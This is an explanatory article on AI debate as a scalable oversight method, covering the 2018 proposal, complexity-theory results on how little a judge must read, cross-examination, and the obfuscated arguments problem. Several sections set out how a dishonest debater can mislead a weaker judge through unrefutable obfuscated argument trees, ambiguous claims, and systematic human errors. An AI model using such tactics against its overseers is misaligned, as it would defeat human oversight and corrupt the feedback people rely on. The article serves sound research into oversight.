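# AI debate as a safety check: what reliable debates cost, how long they run, and which tasks they suit

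## What is AI debate, and what does a debate cost?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides which is right. The judge needs less knowledge and skill than the debaters, much as a jury can decide a case it could not have investigated.

AI debate is a method of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give AI systems accurate feedback when their supervisors have limited skill and time. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert who reads the finished paper could miss this. A second AI system of equal ability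 might point it out, and the expert could then check that specific accusation instead of the whole project.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge names the winner. The judge could simply be told to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses, so neither can benefit from letting the other's lie pass. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, although experimenters usually make one of them defend a wrong answer so that the judge has something to detect.

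The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where this holds, a debater who lies should expect to lose to a competent opponent, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The best-known threat to it is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

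"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers "Alaska". Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. Alice must then find a flaw in that reply or resign.

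The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor signal for stopping, since the judge could feel sure of one answer after the second statement and of the other after the third. Alice also cannot switch from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because giving up her original answer concedes the debate.

Alice and Bob don't mention beaches, summer temperatures or many other considerations that bear on a holiday. All the possible arguments and replies are like a branching tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path is informative because both debaters choose it. If Bali had a worse problem than the passport, Alice would have raised that instead. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still see which of two professionals wins. But a weak debater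 may overlook the decisive objection, and then the path reveals little about the rest of the tree.

### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold such a conversation, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. They trained it beforehand on randomly chosen non-black pixels. With random pixels, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six.

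Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose any pixel but could not misreport it. The judge decided which claimed digit fitted the revealed pixels better, and sided with the honest debater on 85.2% of the images with four pixels and 88.9% with six. A search program, rather than a trained system, chose each debater's moves. It had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, which approximates very strong play. The scoring favored the liar, because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

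Part of the gain came from making the liar name its false digit in advance. In a second version, the judge chose among all ten digits, as it had done with random pixels, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy was then 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. This version is more comparable to the random-pixel test, and by that comparison well-chosen evidence added 11 to 15 percentage points.

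Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. OpenAI suggested on its page about the game that the ban on revealing black pixels may have caused this, since an honest debater could not point to a black spot where an 8 would be white. The experiment used no language and no human judge, and it is mainly of interest today as the first demonstration that a judge that sees very little can do better when opposing debaters choose the evidence.

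Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model in which each debater may reveal N facts about the world. If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater alone can reveal all of them, and the debate gives the right result. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if ten bolts are all sound, and each debater may show the judge nine bolts. The honest debater cannot prove the bridge is safe if the opponent uses its turns on irrelevant parts. In this model, a debate must be about as long as the list of relevant facts.

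### Recursive debate

Debaters can escape that limit by making claims about many facts at once and then arguing over where such a claim fails. Kovařík and Carey say this would likely improve their model. In a recursive debate, which follows this approach, one debater splits the original claim into q subclaims, and the opponent picks one to contest. The first debater then splits that subclaim into q smaller ones, and so on. After d splits, the debate reaches a leaf question, which is small enough for the judge to answer directly. The debate's branching is q, and its depth is d.

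If each split produces q subclaims and there are d successive splits, checking everything means answering q^d leaf questions. With ten subclaims at each split and six splits, that is a million. A single debate displays sixty subclaims and ends in one leaf question. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, an early researcher on debate, described one debater as having a tree in mind and the other as walking down it to look for a flawed leaf. If the search ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be more confident in the whole tree. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the full tree as a computation that would probably give correct answers but is too large to run. A good recursive debate should reach the same answer by following one path.

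### Five different costs

Researchers have measured the cost of a debate in several ways, and a good result on one measure doesn't rule out a bad result on another.

The most obvious cost of a debate is the length of its transcript, which includes everything the debaters write, but the judge may read far less. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count only the bits that a judge must inspect and put no limit on how much the debaters write. For example, one debater may write out a million-line calculation, and the opponent may direct the judge to just one of those lines.

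A third cost is the number of human judgement queries, which are questions that a person has to answer. This number doesn't reflect how hard each question is. For example, "Is this published study sound?" counts as one query, but a careful answer might take a day.

A debate also requires computation by the debaters, which the mathematical part of the 2018 proposal did not limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) measured the debaters' running time, the judge's running time and the judge's queries separately, and showed how much they can differ. Li and colleagues point out that the 2023 method could settle a recursive debate with a single human query, but that its running time would still grow in proportion to q^d. In the example above, the debate would need one human query and a million units of machine work.

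The last factor is the number of debates. Training requires many, and even checking a single answer may require several. Suppose an honest defender of a correct claim never loses, but one debate exposes a false claim only a quarter of the time. It would then take seventeen independent debates to bring the risk of missing a false claim below 1%.

A problem from the 2018 paper illustrates all five costs. The question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^n, the range that fits into n binary digits. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts must be false, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After n rounds one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Until then, the judge only has to add and subtract.

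| Cost | Debate over the primes below 2^200 |
|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 200 rounds, about 40,000 bits |
| What the judge reads | at most the whole transcript, about 5 kilobytes |
| Human judgement queries | at most one, and a computer can answer it |
| Debaters' computation | about 2^100 steps |
| Number of debates | one, if both debaters play perfectly |

The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps. When n is 200, that is 2^100 steps, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The debate therefore requires very little computation from the judge but an impossible amount from the debaters.

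### Terms from complexity theory

The same example shows the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. When n goes from 100 to 200, the number of rounds doubles and the transcript becomes about four times as long. Both grow polynomially, meaning that they stay below some fixed power of the problem's size. The debaters' work goes from about two weeks to 40 trillion years. It grows exponentially, meaning that each fixed increase in size multiplies it by the same factor. The full tree of a recursive debate also grows exponentially with its depth, since every extra level multiplies the number of leaf questions by q. Theorists usually treat polynomial growth as feasible and exponential growth as infeasible. This is a rough convention, because a quantity that grows polynomially can also be too large in practice.

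Two classes of problems recur in the theory of debate. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes, for example, needs only polynomial memory because a program can check the numbers one by one and store only the running total.

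Irving and colleagues used these classes to describe what a second debater adds. A polynomial-time judge who hears from one AI system can settle questions in NP, since the system can supply the proof. If an opponent can reply and both play perfectly over a polynomial number of alternating turns, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE. They offered this as an analogy and did not expect real machine-learning systems to reach all of PSPACE.

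Theorems about debate usually guarantee completeness, meaning that an honest debater can defend a correct claim, and soundness, meaning that an honest opponent can defeat an incorrect one. In the 2023 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest defender of a correct claim must win with probability above one half whatever the opponent does, and the defender of an incorrect claim must win with probability below one half against an honest opponent. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict pushes the first probability towards one and the second towards zero.

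The theory also models human judgement as a black box, which theorists call an oracle. It answers questions with a yes or a no, but one cannot inspect how it reached the answer. The aim, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), is to solve a broad class of problems with few queries to this oracle. The model is realistic in that nobody has the source code of human judgement, but it makes verification harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that some famous theorems about checking the work of a single untrusted system fail once the work involves a black box, and they recover efficient checking by making two systems compete. The model leaves out systematic human error. The oracle's answer to a leaf question counts as correct by definition, so the guarantees do not protect against errors on questions that people reliably get wrong.

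### Training rewards and deployment checks

A developer can use debate in two ways, following a distinction that *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) draws for oversight methods in general. The first is to produce training rewards. The system holds many debates, and a learning algorithm reinforces the behaviour that wins. In the original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, only training requires debates. Once training has made honesty the best strategy, the system can give its answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, so that people would judge only a small share of the debates.

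The second use is to check an answer in deployment, before anyone relies on it. The cost then recurs with every answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run these debates without human judges and trust the first debater's output unless the second points out a flaw. Buhl and colleagues combine both uses in a plan for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The company uses debates to judge all of the agent's actions, and training continues on the results throughout deployment. Each finished research paper then goes through n further debates, and the company uses it only if it passes them all. This rule makes it harder for both flawed and sound papers to pass. If a single debate wrongly rejected a sound paper 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, ten debates would reject about 40% of sound papers.

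The two uses also require different levels of accuracy. A judge who sides with the honest debater in 60 debates out of 100 would be a poor check on individual answers. The same judge may still work as a source of training reward, because honest debaters win more often than dishonest ones and the learning algorithm can detect the difference over thousands of debates. This holds only if the judge's mistakes are random. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training but worry about systematic ones, such as a human bias that a debater can exploit by making certain claims. Training would then reward the debater for learning to make those claims.

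## How little must a judge read when debaters have unlimited computing power?

If two debaters exchange 100 yes-or-no statements, the debate can go 2^100 different ways, and the judge sees only one. In the ideal case, one is enough because both debaters have already worked out all the others.

### One path through the tree of moves

Suppose the judge applies a fixed rule to the finished transcript, so that every possible debate ends in a win for Alice or for Bob. A debater with unlimited computing power can start from these endings and work backwards. On Alice's turn, she is winning if at least one statement she could make leads to a position that she wins. On Bob's turn, she is winning only if every statement he could make does. Both debaters can work back to the start this way and learn who will win before anyone has spoken. The judge cannot do this calculation, and only has to apply the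 rule to the one transcript they produce by playing their best moves.

The halving trick from the debate over primes helps explain Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result. Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. The memory has 2^100 possible states, so the program either finishes within 2^100 steps or loops forever. Alice states how the computation ends and what the memory holds halfway through. If she is wrong about the ending, Bob picks a half that contains an error, and Alice gives the memory state at the middle of that half. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. By then Alice has written about 10,000 bits to describe a computation of up to 2^100 steps.

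Debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. No such debate can settle more, because a computer with polynomial memory can find the winner by exploring the tree of possible debates one branch at a time and remembering only the current branch. This equivalence is older than AI debate, and Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits it to 1976 work by Chandra and Stockmeyer. It requires the number of rounds to grow with the size of the problem, since debates with a fixed number of rounds reach only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes inside PSPACE.

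### Counting the bits a judge reads

So far the judge has been free to read the whole transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of it the judge needs to read. They treat a question as a function f that takes n input bits and returns 0 or 1. Alice argues that the answer is 0 and Bob that it is 1. Both know f and the input, and they take turns writing for a fixed number of rounds. The judge reads individual bits of the input or transcript and can choose each one based on what it has already read.

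The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of look-ups the judge needs for some debate to always give the right answer, provided that the honest debater plays well. Looking up a bit of the input counts towards this number, but the length of the transcript does not.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two protocols for functions that a circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each with two inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

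In one protocol, the debaters work down the circuit one gate at a time. Suppose a shipment may leave port if it has a licence or a waiver, and if it has also passed an inspection or holds an exemption. As a circuit, this rule is two OR gates feeding one AND gate, so its depth is two. Alice claims that the shipment may not leave. She must name a half of the rule that fails, and she picks the half about inspections. Bob, who says the shipment may leave, must then name a condition in that half that is met, and he picks the exemption. The judge decides the debate by checking whether the exemption exists.

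If the shipment breaks the rule, Alice can choose a half in which nothing is true, so Bob has no good reply. If it satisfies the rule, each half contains something true, so Bob can find it whichever half Alice chooses. The judge reads three bits, one for each of the two pointers and one of input. In general, the judge reads at most depth + 1 bits during the descent.

### Cross-examination

The descent works badly on deep circuits. If a million gates form a chain, each taking the output of the one before it, the debaters may have to point a million times, and the judge must follow every pointer.

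Cross-examination avoids this. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit. Bob either accepts her calculation or gives the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, then the value Alice wrote for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the three values are inconsistent, or if he points to the final gate and Alice has written a 1 there, since that concedes his answer. Otherwise Alice wins.

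If the true answer is 0, Alice can write the correct value at every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true answer is 1, Alice must write at least one false value to end with a 0. Her false values may agree with one another over large parts of the circuit, but the earliest one is at a gate whose inputs are correct. That value must be inconsistent with those inputs, so Bob can always point to that gate.

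In a circuit of 2^20 (1,048,576) gates, an address takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits including the three values. The transcript holds more than a million entries, so the judge reads about one bit in 46,000. Doubling the circuit would add one bit to what the judge reads and another million entries to the transcript.

| Circuit with about a million gates | Protocol | Transcript | Judge reads |
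|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree, depth 20 | Descent | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| Balanced tree, depth 20 | Cross-examination | about 1,050,000 bits | 23 bits |
| Chain, depth about a million | Descent | about 1,050,000 bits | about 1,050,000 bits |
| Chain, depth about a million | Cross-examination | about 1,050,000 bits | 23 bits |

On the balanced tree, descent is better on both measures, and cross-examination would make Alice write out a million entries unnecessarily. Cross-examination is useful when the calculation is long and sequential, but the judge can read little only if Alice writes everything out.

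Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads ℓ bits never needs a debate longer than 2^ℓ rounds. The judge's first look-up is always in the same place, the second is in one of two places, the third in one of four, and so on, so there are fewer than 2^ℓ places where the judge could ever look. The debaters can skip any round that contains none of these places. The honest debater imagines some reply from the opponent in that round and continues from there. For a judge who reads 23 bits, the limit is about 8.4 million rounds.

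### Why a logarithmic number of bits is enough

The judge's work is a calculation, so Alice and Bob can cross-examine it too. They first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would reach a verdict on that debate, and Bob points to one error. If the judge's calculation needs a circuit of m gates, the judge reads only log2(m) + 3 bits.

In the debate over primes below 2^200, the judge might have to read the whole transcript of about 40,000 bits. If checking it takes a circuit of a billion gates, cross-examination would reduce the reading to 33 bits but lengthen the transcript to about a billion bits. Applying cross-examination again to the new judge doesn't help, because the new judge's circuit can be about as large as the old one.

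This leads to the paper's main theorem, that a judge who reads O(log n) bits (at most a constant multiple of log n) can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the program advice of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

The cross-examination just described proves one direction. A polynomial-time judge has a circuit of at most n^c gates for some constant c, and log(n^c) = c·log n. In the other direction, a judge who reads a·log n bits needs at most n^a rounds, which is polynomial. The advice can contain a table of every place the judge might look and every verdict it might give. The rest is an ordinary debate of polynomial length, which PSPACE/poly covers.

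The judge cannot do much better than this. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to look at any of them, and a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look. For an input of n bits, the judge must therefore read at least about log2(n) bits. For example, suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so the judge must read at least 20 bits.

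The number of bits guaranteed to be enough for the judge depends on the size of the circuit. For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, the judge would read only 43 bits if the circuit has n^2 gates and 63 if it has n^3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for an input this long, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum and too low as a general figure.

It will be hard to prove that any particular practical problem requires the judge to read much more than the minimum. If a problem in NP required the judge to read log2(n) + 6 bits, cross-examination would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n, so proving this would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

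### Judges who read at random

Judges who may flip coins and accept a small chance of error appear to need to read even less. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that, with the right debate format, a judge can settle any question in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits at randomly chosen places. The judge never rejects a correct claim and accepts an incorrect one at most half the time. Ten independent checks of the same transcript bring that error rate below one in a thousand.

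Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a randomised judge with an error rate of at most one third must read at least log2(n) − 3 bits. This is compatible with the 1995 result because they count the bits a judge reads from the input, while the 1995 paper counts only those read from the debate. A judge also saves bits by choosing places at random instead of reading Bob's address, which takes up 20 of the 23 bits in the million-gate example.

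A judge can rely on random samples of a debate only if the transcript is suitably encoded. Condon and colleagues have the debaters use an error-correcting code, which spreads each statement over many bits. A false statement then affects so much of the transcript that a few random samples will probably reveal it. The encoding adds length. According to Drucker, earlier methods had each debater restate all previous moves at every turn, which alone made the length grow quadratically. His method keeps the transcript nearly proportional to the size of the original judge's circuit. But a person can't interpret a few random bits of encoded text, so an opponent who points to a specific mistake helps a human judge more.

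### From bits to human attention

Like the number of human judgement queries, the bit count is a poor guide to how long a human judge needs. In the million-gate example, software could follow Bob's 20-bit address, and the person would only compare three values, which takes a second. Judging whether a study is sound can take much longer, even though the verdict is a single bit.

Cross-examination also requires a circuit that all parties know. Alice can write out the judge's calculation when the judge is a program, but nobody can write out a human judge's reasoning gate by gate. One workaround is to treat each human judgement as a single gate. Alice predicts what the person would say, and the person answers only the question that Bob disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such questions would change the total work required, and whether judges of debates between real language models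 can read as little as the theory predicts.

People may also struggle to judge one step in isolation. Irving and colleagues discuss a proof of several thousand pages in a field that the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the debate narrows until one small inference remains. The judge may be able to see that the inference is valid without knowing what its terms mean. Alice cannot then move on to another lemma, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and they didn't know whether human judges could do it reliably. They also considered debates of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. The PSPACE result still holds with this limit, but they thought that people might make more mistakes.

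Experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 supported this worry. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. They measured the judge's effort in minutes and wanted over 90% correct verdicts after at most ten minutes of reading. Early free-form debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could avoid questions and steer attention away from the weak part of the argument.

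The team then made the debaters focus on one narrow claim at a time. But a claim of at most 250 characters is often ambiguous, and the dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning was convenient. For example, a debater might call a drug "safe" and mean safe for healthy adults when asked about the trials, but safe for everyone when recommending it. The judge decided on the final claim but sometimes had to read earlier rounds to understand it, whereas a gate in a circuit has a fixed meaning and needs no such context.

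Barnes and colleagues responded with a different form of cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made an earlier statement. The copies cannot communicate, so one asked to define "safe" can't tailor its definition to what will be useful later. A liar must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed account to attack, or risk contradictions that the opponent can quote. The questioner may ask roughly ten times but show the judge only one answer, so most of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

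Both forms of cross-examination make the liar stick to one version of events. In the circuit protocol, Alice writes out every value, whereas a questioned copy reveals only the details the opponent asks about. In theory, questioning copies greatly extends what debate can handle, from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof may be exponentially long, too long for Alice to write down. The researchers reported that the method also seemed to help in practice. Only AI debaters can actually be copied, so the human experiments had to approximate copies, for instance with teams of two.

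The theorems about reading all assume that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge who misreads each bit 1% of the time would read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time. A majority vote among several judges can correct random slips, but not systematic errors. If people reliably misjudge one type of step, Alice can place her false value on a step of that type, and Bob gains nothing by pointing to it. In a transcript of a million entries, she has many places to try. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error among its open problems.

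The bit count also excludes the debaters' computation. This hardly matters for a circuit of a million gates, because a computer can evaluate all of them almost instantly. Bob can redo the whole calculation and compare it with Alice's. Harder problems, such as counting the primes below 2^200, require far more computation than any real debater could do. If Bob lacks the computing power to redo the calculation, he may be sure that Alice's conclusion is false but unable to say which entry is wrong. The judge would then have no address to look up, and Alice would win.

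## Why can a false argument cost more to refute than to make?

At OpenAI in 2019, Beth Barnes argued both sides of a physics question about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that without friction the two jets must go equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. As the dishonest debater, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, and concluded that one jet goes further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Barnes and colleagues admitted that the perpetual motion argument might persuade a judge anyway, but they wanted each debate to be decided by one small claim rather than by which of two long arguments seemed stronger overall.

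Kovařík and Carey described a milder problem in the same year. Some misleading arguments are quick to make but slow to refute, so a dishonest debater can stall until the judge runs out of patience. These arguments do have a refutation, though a long one, whereas Barnes had none of any length.

### The debates of 2020

Barnes and Paul Christiano spent much of 2020 trying to write rules under which honest debaters would reliably win. Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and involved melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The debaters were colleagues and paid contractors who understood the physics.

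The judges were online workers, and many of the early ones were careless. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test that fixed this. A judge had to answer all five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected attentive people who didn't know much physics. Another person, the "question-definer", who didn't see the debate, settled disputes about what a question meant.

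In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020), Barnes advertised for people with a talent for deception to play the dishonest side. She also offered $30 an hour to anyone willing to train as an honest debater, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months. Judges had five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes later said on AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team watched how people tried to win dishonestly and changed the rules to stop them.

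The rules kept two repairs from 2019, narrow rounds against evasion and the questioning of copies against ambiguous wording. In each round, both debaters answered a question and supported their answers with smaller questions and answers, one of which became the topic of the next round. Barnes and Christiano made several other repairs:

- A debater's claims can all be true and still give a false impression. For example, a company's sales may have risen in the three cities a debater mentions and collapsed everywhere else. Every round therefore included the question of which answer is better given everything both sides have said, and the honest debater could take the next round there.
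- A dishonest debater could keep steering the debate back to the same question. Under the new rules, choosing the next topic cost a small part of a debater's score. An honest debater recovers the fee by exposing a lie, but a liar who faces a sound argument never does.
- Exaggerated confidence used to pay. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% looks better than one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Barnes and Christiano switched to a score that measures how much probability each debater gave to the truth. With a logarithmic score, the exaggeration costs over 250 times as much when the claim is false as it gains when the claim is true.

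None of these changes helped with the problem of the two pipes, which Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem. A few flawed steps make the whole argument invalid, but the argument is too large to search step by step, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

### A composite number defended as prime

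The simplest example uses prime numbers. The number 999,985,999,949 is the product of the primes 999,983 and 1,000,003, but Alice claims it is prime. If she is wrong, the number must have a factor between 2 and a million. She divides the numbers up to a million into ten ranges of 100,000 and says that none of them contains a factor.

Nine of these ten subclaims are true, and the false one is about the range from 900,001 to 1,000,000. If Bob contests it, Alice divides it into ten ranges of 10,000, and again only one of her subclaims is false. After six correct choices Bob reaches the number 999,983, and the judge can do the division and see that Alice was wrong. But if Bob makes one wrong choice, he ends up in a range where everything Alice says is true, and he loses.

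A computer can factor a twelve-digit number almost instantly, so Bob would make the right choices here. Barnes and Christiano instead used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast methods such as the Miller–Rabin test show that a number like this is composite without finding a factor, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. But Bob would have to know roughly where a factor lies to pick the right range. If he could reliably pick the right range, he could factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor a number like this.

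Alice splits each range into ten, so she needs about 309 splits to get down to single numbers. This means writing down about 3,090 ranges, which takes only simple arithmetic. If Bob guesses at every split, his chance of reaching the factor is roughly one in 10^308. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, and not knowing them helps her because her behaviour can't reveal where the false subclaim is.

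### How many debates a blind search needs

When Bob cannot tell which subclaim is false, he has to choose at random. With q subclaims at each split, he picks the false one with probability 1/q. He must do this d times in a row to reach the single false leaf, so he succeeds with probability q^-d. For q = 10 and d = 6, that is one in a million.

Repeating the debate raises the chance of finding the flaw only slowly. The chance that N independent debates all miss the false leaf is (1 − q^-d)^N, and reducing it to δ takes about q^d × ln(1/δ) debates. In the example, it takes about 690,000 debates to have a 50% chance of finding the flaw, 2.3 million for a 90% chance and 4.6 million for 99%. At five minutes per verdict, one person would need about 190 years of full-time work to judge 4.6 million debates.

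Checking every leaf once would take less work. It requires a million verdicts and is certain to find the flaw, whereas independent random debates often revisit the same leaves. For an argument like this, debate loses the efficiency that was supposed to justify it.

A cleverer search would not help Bob much. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of queries for arguments in which every subclaim must be true. In their setting, Bob sees the whole tree and can choose each question based on earlier answers, but he can learn whether a leaf is true only by asking the human oracle. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, he and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε) × q^d queries. For 90% reliability in the example, they need at least 800,000 queries.

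The outlook is much better if the argument is small or contains many flaws:

| Leaf questions | False leaves | Chance that one random debate finds a flaw | Debates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% | about 4.6 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 44 |

Barnes and colleagues gave a rule of thumb for this in 2019. If Bob must choose blindly between two halves of an argument, each choice puts about half of the remaining errors out of his reach. If there were 1,000 errors to start with, he can still reach about one after ten choices. If the debate runs for many more rounds than log2 of the number of errors, he will probably find none.

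### Obfuscation without cryptography

Barnes and Christiano show that a debater can build an obfuscated argument out of ordinary claims, not only out of special problems like factoring. Judges therefore can't prevent obfuscation just by distrusting arguments that resemble such problems.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F in formal logic. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and Bob can only guess which.

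Alice can defend both claims in the same way with new statements B and C. This produces four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so twenty rounds would produce more than a million. Alice only needs enough statements that neither debater can settle.

The version for physics debates is looser. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were correct and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater asserts it and repeats the process for the next subclaim. If the disputed claim eventually happens to be true, the debater can defend it honestly. Even if that never happens, the debater accumulates false assumptions, and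 enough of them make it easy to argue for a false conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. In their examples, they saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim in the tree.

### Why the judge cannot reject such arguments on sight

Honest arguments can also be long and fail because of a single error, so a judge who distrusted every argument like that could distrust honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest argument trees, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. In a third tree, one of the honest debater's claims would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on it, and the debater would have had to restructure that part.

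A dishonest debater can therefore use Bob's complaint against him. When Bob presents a long, correct argument, Alice replies that it must contain a mistake, although she can't say where. In both cases, the judge sees one debater vouch for a complicated argument and the other insist that it has a hidden flaw. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct too.

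Having the debaters state probabilities doesn't solve this. In the two honest trees, their largest disagreement about a leaf was roughly 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was unreasonable to expect. In a tree with one false leaf in a million, the disagreement about any single leaf would be far smaller.

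An honest debater's actual reasons for believing an answer may not convince a judge. A physicist may see the answer at once by using concepts and instincts developed over years of solving problems. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to replace these shortcuts with many small steps, and the argument can become so unwieldy that the physicist would no longer notice an error in it.

### Which large arguments remain trustworthy

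Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust a large argument only if a debater could find its flaws by "recursing randomly", or choosing each next subclaim blindly. One can therefore trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that many steps must be wrong for its conclusion to be wrong, as when a claim rests on a large majority of independent studies.

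Debate could still help people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided. But these arguments may have to be small compared with the amount of computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough.

They also expressed this in terms of complexity classes. The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They put the boundary at MA if debaters are limited to polynomial time. MA is roughly NP with a judge who can also use random numbers. Debaters could then no longer vouch for an exponentially large argument by exploring one path through it.

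Buhl and colleagues later called this problem the main way debate could fail to reach the answer that the full argument tree would give. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it among debate's remaining problems and says that finding a fix is an area of active research.

The experimental evidence is weaker than this might suggest. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the 2020 work, so debaters may tend towards it in some settings. Barnes was more cautious on AXRP in 2021. She said the team had come up with a number of such arguments and looked them over, but had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. She didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced, although she was pessimistic herself and expected debate to be significantly less powerful than she had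 hoped.

### Objections and replies

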